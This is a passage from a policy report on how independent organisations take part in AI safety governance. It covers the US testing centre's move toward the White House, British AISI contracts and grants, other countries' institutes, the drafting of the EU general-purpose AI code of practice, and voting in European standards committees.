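Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

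An Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November gave a similar account from different sources. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but both describe the centre reporting to the White House.

The centre was already weak. It had a small budget and had lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days of his being hired in April, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting director.

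CAISSI had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It did publish draft guidance on uplift on 24 November, but that guidance covers how to test a model, not how actual models performed. Independent evaluators could have compared the missing reports with their own results and pointed out any test that looked too easy.

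Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. They have no public example of this at CAISSI, and the halt in publication has other possible causes, including a lack of staff and leadership. The worry is still reasonable, because the administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI and would not welcome a bad test result for one of them. It has mattered more since September, when President Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact but did not explain how the government would check that they did.

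Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing centre with $10 million and no permanent director can't do much with its independence, and OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give it more support. CAISSI has a role in the administration's testing of frontier models before release, and developers are more likely to cooperate with officials who have the president's attention. If the White House increased the budget and let the centre publish its results, including embarrassing ones, evaluators and think tanks would gain a stronger partner. ABC News had not reported a larger budget or a return to publishing test reports by early November.

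## How other governments involve independent organisations

Members of NIST's consortium get a place in a task group, but no funding and no right to see unreleased models. Britain, by contrast, mostly buys work from independent organisations or gives them grants. Canada lets a research charity distribute much of its AI safety funding, while South Korea, India and China bring institutions into networks that include few campaigners.

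Each role has drawbacks for an independent organisation. A contractor works close to the testing but has to satisfy a client. A grantee can propose its own question, but only within limits set by the funder. A member can speak in meetings, usually at its own expense. An outsider may publish whatever it likes but often lacks the information to criticise accurately.

### Contractors in Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but it has bought tests from outside organisations almost from the beginning. In January 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a £235,084 contract with FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, for tests of what models can do in biology when they have software tools. According to DSIT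 (2024), it awarded the contract without competition because only FutureHouse could supply the service. The contract may have produced the biology questions used in the joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a non-profit research group, won a much larger contract in July 2025 to research and test models' hacking skills and ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, and quality counted for 70% of the score against 20% for price, so a non-profit can win this kind of work against real competition. But Rethink Priorities has also handled money and paperwork for other research groups, including Apollo Research in its early days, so the organisation named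 on a contract may not be the one that did the testing.

The institute has also paid for outside tests in bulk. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for external evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. RAND Europe received £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, a listing on a commercial procurement site. A think tank can do that work without access to unreleased models.

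A contract pays an evaluator's staff and can let them test unreleased models, but the institute chooses what they study. An evaluator hired to measure hacking skills can't spend the money on checking whether the institute's other tests are too easy. It could publish such criticism outside the contract, but it might then worry about getting another contract. This is a guess based on the incentives, and there is no known case of it.

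A contractor's access also depends on the institute's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked leading developers to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models. Any evaluator due to test a new model in those 17 days would have had to wait, regardless of its contract.

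Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to build a British testing industry. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body, UKAS, would certify the firms that met them. This would probably suit evaluators, since certified firms would find it easier to win public and private work. The plan offers less to think tanks and rights groups, which have no test to certify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also advise the institute against becoming a research funder, a role it had already taken on.

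### British grants and their conditions

The institute's first grant scheme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000. The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied to the first round of the Alignment Project. Reviewers cut them to 101 and then chose 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total available was £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Many of the ideas came from academics, including economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit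 founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.

Grantees have more freedom than contractors because they propose the project. They still have conditions to meet, many of which appear in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

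- A grantee can't use the money for lobbying, whether by its own staff or an outside firm.
- A "research sponsor" from the institute helps shortlisted applicants revise their plans, and then typically holds monthly calls with the winners.
- Funders decide on any limits to publication case by case, and grantees should ask about them before releasing results.

The lobbying rule does little harm to a think tank that can pay for its campaigning with other income. The publication rule is too vague, because a researcher would want to know the limits before spending a year on a project. But it at least concerns the results of the funded work, while NIST's clearance rule may extend to opinion pieces that a member writes with its own money.

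Small organisations may struggle most with the Challenge Fund's payment schedule. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Unlike a university, a charity with three employees may be unable to cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

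British government grants can also include money from AI developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also fund it. A non-profit that refuses money from AI companies on principle would therefore have to check who funded a grant, even one from a government programme.

When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run more "academic grant programs". If the institute means "academic" strictly, non-profits may lose income they had reason to expect, and any that hired staff in the hope of a second grant would have to find the money elsewhere.

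### The AI Standards Hub

Britain handles AI standards separately. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, launched the AI Standards Hub on 12 October 2022 with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). BSI represents Britain in international standard setting, and NPL is the country's measurement laboratory. The government supports the hub, which it had announced as a pilot that January.

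None of the AI Standards Hub's three partners is a campaigning group. A charity uses the hub's services rather than joining it the way it would join NIST's consortium. The hub keeps a searchable database of standards, runs training and events, and publishes research. One of its stated aims is to give special consideration to civil-society groups and small companies, which are usually scarce on standards committees.

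An outsider, such as someone at a disability charity, can use the hub to find out which standard on automated hiring is open for comment, learn how the committee works and decide whether to spend time on it. But the hub doesn't write the standards, so the charity must still join a BSI committee or send in comments to affect the wording, and fund that work itself.

The evidence that the hub works is thin. In Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (2023), nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the hub was already helping Britain's AI community to influence and engage with standards. These were opinions about a service, from people many of whom had presumably used it because they already cared about standards. A better measure would be how many charities joined a committee afterwards and whether they stayed.

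The hub is still running, and NPL has announced a new centre for AI measurement alongside it. In June 2026, the British government also started an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. This is closer to a membership body than the hub is. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives its aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption. The consortium grew out of a 2025 plan to turn AI testing into a recognised profession, so it will matter more to people who sell assessments than to groups that speak for the people affected.

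### Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and China

The other national arrangements are smaller or newer than Britain's, and independent organisations have a less visible part in most of them.

| Country | Start | Convener | Outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body | No general membership; mainly ministries and public research institutes |
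| Canada | November 2024 | The federal innovation ministry | CIFAR, a research charity, which funds other researchers |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | 24 founding members from industry, universities and research institutes |
| India | January 2025 | The IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | A network of partner institutions, mainly academic |
| China | February 2025 | A group of leading research institutions, with official backing | Universities, laboratories and state think tanks |

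Canada gives an outside body the most responsibility. Its institute (CAISI in English, the same initials as the American centre in 2025) began with C$50 million over five years. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs a research programme with C$27 million of that. One of its early projects aims to help courts deal with evidence faked with AI. CIFAR and the institute also help fund Britain's Alignment Project.

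When a charity awards the grants, a minister finds it harder to stop awkward research, because somebody outside the ministry chooses the researchers. But CIFAR has run much of Canada's national AI strategy with federal money since 2017, so it could hardly ignore a government that wanted different priorities. The arrangement also favours scientists. A think tank that wants to question the institute's direction, or a tenants' group worried about automated lettings, has no obvious research grant to apply for.

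South Korea's consortium is the one most like NIST's. Its founding members included Naver and Kakao, the country's big internet companies, and leading universities. The government described the members as coming from industry, academia and research, which leaves no clear place for consumer or civil-liberties groups. The country's AI law took effect in January 2026 and gave the institute a statutory basis. That should make the institute more durable, so a consumer group left out in 2024 has more reason to ask for a place now.

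Japan has mostly limited outside groups to reading its published work. In September 2024 its AI safety institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. A Japanese non-profit could use or criticise the guides, but it would have to guess at the arguments between ministries that shaped them. Some Japanese testers took part in the exercise that Humane Intelligence helped Singapore run in late 2024, so they may have contributed more directly to Singapore's work than to their own government's.

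India's AI safety institute works as a hub with partner institutions, and the official invitation to partners in 2025 went to academic institutions. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it set aside only about 205 million of roughly 104 billion rupees, or 0.2%, for "safe and trusted AI". The mission backed some outside work before the institute existed, including an open-source toolkit from CivicDataLab, a civic-technology group, which won support in October 2024. The toolkit lets people affected by an algorithm take part in auditing it. India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, but its general AI guidelines remain voluntary.

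The definition of an independent organisation fits China worst. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes, and it draws on existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another participant, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank but belongs to the industry ministry. In July 2026 CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A foreign evaluator that accepts would be working with part of the Chinese state, though it might still consider this worthwhile to get common tests.

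Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, comes closer to the definition. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Concordia contributed by publishing something others could use, as METR did with its time horizons.

### Groups outside the richest countries

Few civil-society organisations try to influence AI. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such groups, surveyed its members, and its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports that only 17% seek to affect how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

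CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology* reports 293 responses, so 17% is about 50 organisations. The respondents were CIVICUS members who chose to answer, and CIVICUS gives neither a response rate nor a breakdown by country. Many work on subjects such as disability or press freedom, and a survey of small British charities might well find a similar figure. The survey therefore can't measure the gap between rich and poor countries. Its more telling result is that about twice as many groups want to influence AI as are trying to.

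Respondents described several barriers to taking part. A Ugandan group said it lacked the money to attend meetings and the expertise to argue its case there. A Nigerian respondent said the country had too few people who could audit a company's system for bias. Others mentioned visas, the price of internet data for online meetings and the dominance of English. One organisation in Afghanistan avoided the subject because of security concerns. An open invitation like NIST's won't help a group that can't spare anyone to take part.

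Funding is a different obstacle in India, according to Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, a policy non-profit. Verma told CIVICUS that funders are generous to people who want to build a safety institute or work with the government on rules. For those who ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all, "There is no money for that research." This is one expert's view, and India's support for CivicDataLab counts slightly against it, though better audits of a policing system don't address the objection that the police shouldn't have the system.

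Training would help with some of these problems but not with closed meetings. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, is based on interviews with six people from civil-society groups that took part in the EU AI Act or Council of Europe talks. It concluded that the institutions were as much to blame as the groups' lack of technical knowledge, and that public pressure sometimes worked when formal participation didn't. Six interviews can't settle the matter, but there is some support from Brazil, where CIVICUS credits campaigners with pushing back an early AI bill that industry favoured. The stronger bill that followed had not become law when CIVICUS wrote, and companies were lobbying against it.

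Most of these groups depend on their governments to represent them internationally. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its members are governments and their institutes. Outside experts have attended some meetings, but civil society has no seat.

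Kenya was the only African founder of the network. A Kenyan group that wants the network to consider its concerns has to persuade the Kenyan government first, and one of the Kenyan organisations in the CIVICUS survey complained of "closed-door policymaking". Governments can still do some of what rights groups ask for. In 2025, members of the network tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, which few commercial safety tests cover well. Such tests are less likely to show which requests worry Kenyans most.

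Some evidence suggests that governments and other groups want different things. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The other groups included companies and academics as well as charities, and the submissions weren't a representative sample, so the split is only a rough guide. It still casts some doubt on the idea that a government's delegate can stand in for the country's independent organisations.

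All 193 member states could attend that dialogue alongside civil society, which makes it far more open than the network of institutes. It also focuses much less on testing, and some participants in a later discussion found it abstract. Under its present mandate, it will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, and groups from poorer countries will need travel money and US visas to attend.

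## The EU code of practice: who had access and whose comments changed the text

The EU code of practice was easier to follow from a distance because its meetings were mostly online. Drafting ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and produced three public drafts before the final text. The drafters explained many of their changes in notes, so the code is the best-documented test of whether independent organisations can change AI rules that companies care about.

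### How the drafting worked

The EU's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held an online opening session on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They formed a "plenary" with four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the "systemic risks" of the most capable models, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. Of these, one dealt with assessing the risks, one with reducing them by technical means and one with managing them within a company.

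The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. According to their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024), it selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Most were academics, but Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, and Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. They took part as individual experts, not as delegates of their employers, but they had far more control over the wording than any organisation that only sent comments.

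Participants could comment on each draft in working-group meetings or in writing, normally within two weeks. They had almost four weeks for the second draft, from 19 December to 15 January, but this period included the Christmas holidays. Model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models, also met the drafters in separate workshops. The first took place in October 2024, and the AI Office scheduled the fourth for late March 2025, two weeks after the third draft. The final code followed on 10 July.

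### Access to the drafters

Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process by interviewing insiders and analysing lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Their April 2025 study, *Coded for Privileged Access*, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code.

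The providers' main advantage was their own workshops, which about 350 other organisations couldn't attend. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office promised to send the minutes to other participants but never did. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they reacted with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

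Civil-society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. By then, officials were telling them to expect only minor changes, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19. Reporters Without Borders had walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence let officials "rubber stamp" the result.

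Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Commission included civil society, which the AI Act didn't require, and also gave model providers direct access.

The investigators campaign against corporate lobbying, and several of their sources were anonymous, but the Commission's description of the procedure confirms their central point. The Commission invited providers to the workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because they were the code's main addressees. This reason is sensible, because engineers would struggle to explain the flaws in a proposed test at a meeting of several hundred people who cannot unmute themselves.

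The Commission's response to the study is less convincing. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. But providers had one more channel than everybody else. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that a few leading American companies had also received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired from a senior post at the Commission and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a think tank, so they may have had good information, but they were also arguing for a stricter code.

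The think tank CEPS, which had earlier criticised companies' power over JTC 21, also helped to run the process. The AI Office hired it alongside two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera. Insiders told the investigators that the contractors collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a partnership award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

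Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that a summary left out an inconvenient argument, but participants had no obvious way to check.

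### Were developers outnumbered?

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. The CCIA had made the same point when it put developers at 4% of participants. Whether they were right depends on what one counts, because the published figures measure different things:

- **About 1,000** is the number of participants. It probably includes several people from some organisations, as well as academics who joined in their own name.
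- **Nearly 400** is the number of organisations approved to take part, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.
- **About 350** is the number of organisations outside the provider workshops. That leaves somewhat more than 30 providers, which fits the investigators' finding that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited.
- **427 and 354** are the numbers of submissions to the opening consultation and of responses to the first draft.

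Developers were therefore about 4% of participants and 8% of organisations, so Google was right that they were a small minority. But participants had no votes, so the majority could use its numbers only to move questions up a list. Thirty companies could talk directly to the drafters in every round, while 350 organisations competed for ten questions.

### Three provisions through the drafts

Because access matters only if it affects the text, the table follows three provisions on the most capable models from the second draft to the final chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) completed that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in July.

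| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Companies must use outside assessors if they can't show that a model adds no new risk, or if they lack the expertise themselves. They may rely on their own tests if they can't find a qualified assessor. | Companies must use outside assessors unless the model counts as sufficiently safe. | Companies must use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. |
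| Risks that every company must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | The same list without discrimination | The same four risks as in the third draft |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment, with confidential reporting channels, deadlines for replies and protection from retaliation | A shorter commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities | Protection from retaliation appears only among examples of a healthy risk culture. |

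**Outside evaluation** divided participants from the beginning. In their notes on the second draft, the drafters recorded that some had asked for stricter requirements than in the first, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors, that assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a system of approval before release. The drafters responded by listing when a company needed an outside assessor and clarifying that it could reject the assessor's recommendations if it explained why.

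The third draft was firmer, and the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for providers "to self-exclude from independent external assessment". But *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to encourage external assessment rather than require it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. It pointed out that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing.

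The final code makes outside evaluation compulsory, which companies had opposed. It keeps an exemption for companies that look for an outside evaluator and fail to find one, which reflects their complaint that evaluators are in short supply. It also narrows the evaluators' role. The second draft would have had them carry out "relevant parts" of the risk assessment, but under the final code they only test the model, and the company judges the risk.

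This provision counts against the view that participation only lends legitimacy, because companies opposed it throughout. But the comments may not be why it was included. Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper that called for outside scrutiny of frontier models, so at least one drafter favoured the idea before anyone commented.

**The list of systemic risks** changed in the companies' favour. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, and the drafters did so in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the range of risks had narrowed. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), the members wrote to the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act.

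Participants could also criticise the code publicly without losing their place, whereas members of NIST's consortium need clearance to speak publicly. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that belonged to three of the working groups, published its comments on the third draft, warning that the text was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list of systemic risks. The final code still requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them much more discretion over which ones they identify.

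Even without pressure from Google, the drafters could have taken discrimination off the compulsory list because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, cheap hiring system can discriminate just as badly as a large one. Industry also didn't get everything it asked for. The unsigned lobby paper argued that harmful manipulation should become optional too, since it depends heavily on how a company deploys a model, but the drafters kept it on the compulsory list.

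The drafters expanded **whistleblower protection** in December 2024 because various participants had asked them to spell out the main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute described the protections as "seemingly stripped back", and in July the drafters removed the separate commitment. They had warned participants that suggestions included in the second draft might not be in the final code.

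It is unclear who wanted the cut. The unsigned lobby paper objects to a long list of provisions but doesn't mention whistleblowers. The directive applies whether or not the code repeats it, so the drafters may just have been removing repetition. The cut probably matters most to researchers in California, where many of the leading developers' staff work and European employment law does little to help them.

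### What the drafts can prove

As with NIST's guidance on misuse, a change that matched somebody's request may have been made for another reason, such as a legal problem that the drafters found themselves. Campaigners also tend to publicise the provisions on which companies won. Companies appear to have had much more influence on the treatment of discrimination than on outside evaluation, so looking at either alone would give a misleading picture of their influence on the code.

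The drafters' notes are better evidence, because they sometimes include both the request and the response. For example, providers feared that sending a safety report to the AI Office might imply that they needed its approval before releasing a model. In the second draft, the drafters made clear that the report was due only by the time of release. Providers clearly influenced that provision. But the notes identify participants only by group, so no think tank can use them to prove that its comment changed the text.

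A fuller study would code every submission by author and request, as Yackee and Yackee did for American regulations. It would also need the minutes of the provider workshops. Even these records would not capture the companies' strongest pressure, the threat not to sign. A voluntary code that no leading developer signs is nearly worthless, and Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would refuse. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some officials had come to judge the code by its signatures, which let companies use refusal as leverage. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Think tanks had no comparable leverage because the code's success did not depend on their signatures.

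On copyright, the technology companies' opponents were mostly authors and publishers with money at stake. Even so, between the second and third drafts, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. A source at a non-profit said that companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. How much a provision would burden developers may therefore have mattered more than whether its supporters were charities or businesses.

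Observers mostly think companies gained from the process. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said providers "obtained important concessions", according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)*, a legal paper, also concludes that industry shaped the code significantly, but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati, so it is not fully independent evidence.

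Companies didn't always want the same things, either. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised the third draft in its comments, *EU AI Act*, for no longer encouraging large developers to share their evaluations. Many independent evaluators would agree, since shared evaluations would let them build on tests that the developers had already paid for.

### Who signed

The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce (2026)*, a compliance newsletter, had reported 29 signatories in February, and it is unclear why the official list is shorter.

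Meta has not signed the code, and neither have leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The AI Act still binds them if they offer models in the EU, but they can't use the code to show that they comply. Google and Microsoft, which had both lobbied hard against parts of the drafts, may have signed partly because of the concessions.

### Applying and changing the code in 2026

The code's meaning now depends partly on how people interpret it. Signatories discuss how to apply it in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed measures on safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Think tanks can't join as signatories because they have no models to sign for. The taskforce resembles the earlier provider workshops,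 but no plenary meets alongside it.

The European Commission also publishes advice on interpreting the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies priorities and a detailed checklist for one commitment, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The same commitment includes the measure on healthy risk culture, which contains the remaining language on whistleblowers. The report covers that measure in less depth, on the grounds that the division of responsibilities needed more explanation. Companies will probably find less guidance on protecting whistleblowers than they would have if it were a separate commitment.

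Independent organisations have a clearer role in two advisory bodies under the AI Act. Members of the Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents the non-commercial side, and an executive from a Portuguese AI company the commercial side. Civil society is therefore formally an equal partner in leading the forum, which it never was in drafting the code. But the forum only advises, and in November it was still choosing which subjects to work on. The options included AI agents and AI companions.

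The Scientific Panel of independent experts has a stronger power. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. As with the thirteen drafters, people from think tanks gain most influence here when officials appoint them as individual experts.

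On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Companies must reply to the AI Office, but outside groups have no right to read the replies.

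Three think tanks and non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that autumn to ask for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined them. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their concern is justified, because a company initially decides for itself whether its new model is similar enough to an older one to avoid outside evaluation. Uuk, who reported the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict rules.

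Outsiders have no simple way to force a change to the code, although the AI Office can encourage and facilitate an update. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from keeping information on energy use that the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. An organisation that missed its chance to correct a sentence in spring 2025 may have to wait for the next round of drafting.

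## Technical standards committees: who can take part and who can vote

The code of practice covers general-purpose models, and its drafters could adopt a think tank's suggestion simply because they found it convincing. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU leaves much of the detail to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. There, a think tank has to persuade other experts, many of whom work for companies, and then enough national standards bodies have to vote for the text.

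### From request to Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by asking CEN and CENELEC for standards. Its first request on AI, made in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. The Commission replaced that request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. Before sending a request, it consults four publicly funded groups: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies. They are known as Annex III organisations, after the annex to a 2012 regulation that sets out who qualifies.

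None of the four specialises in civil liberties or the dangers of advanced AI, so groups that do must take part by another route. Some European organisations, such as Equinet, have liaison status, which lets them attend and speak. Otherwise an organisation can join a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, and ask to be one of its experts. A multinational company can do this in every country where it has a branch, but a think tank with one office can usually do it in only one.

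Experts write the standards in five working groups. At this stage they speak for themselves or their employers, not their countries, and a convenor judges when they have reached consensus. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explained in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company can offer its internal risk management policy as a first draft, but a charity that has never sold an AI system probably has nothing comparable.

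National bodies make the committee's formal decisions. In each country a "mirror committee" of interested organisations agrees on a position, which the national delegation must present at JTC 21's plenary meetings. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment for about three months, and the national bodies vote on it. The experts revise the text, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote, in which they can accept or reject the final version but not rewrite it.

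CEN and CENELEC weight these votes by population. A draft passes if at least 55% of the national bodies voting support it and their countries contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have about 40% of the population of the 34 member countries, so together they could block a draft that the other 30 supported. A charity that can afford to join only one mirror committee, and can choose which, will therefore get more influence for its money in Germany than in Malta.

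The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request before citing it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally after that, but an independent organisation can only ask them to do so.

| Step | Expert from a national body | Liaison organisation | Annex III organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Can lobby its government | Can lobby the Commission | Advises the Commission, which consults it |
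| Drafting | Proposes and disputes text | Proposes and disputes text | Does the same with EU funding, and may lead a group |
| Committee decisions | Helps to form the national position, and may present it as a delegate | Speaks but can't vote | Speaks but can't vote |
| Public enquiry | Comments and helps to decide the national vote | Comments | Comments |
| Formal vote | Helps to decide the national vote | Has no vote | Has no vote |
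| Check and citation | Can lobby the Commission | Can lobby the Commission | Can lobby the Commission |

An independent organisation probably has most influence during drafting, when a good argument can change the wording and countries do not vote, but others can undo that work later. According to the European Commission, Annex III organisations told evaluators that patchy participation in the national committees reduced their impact at European level.

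### Who the members are

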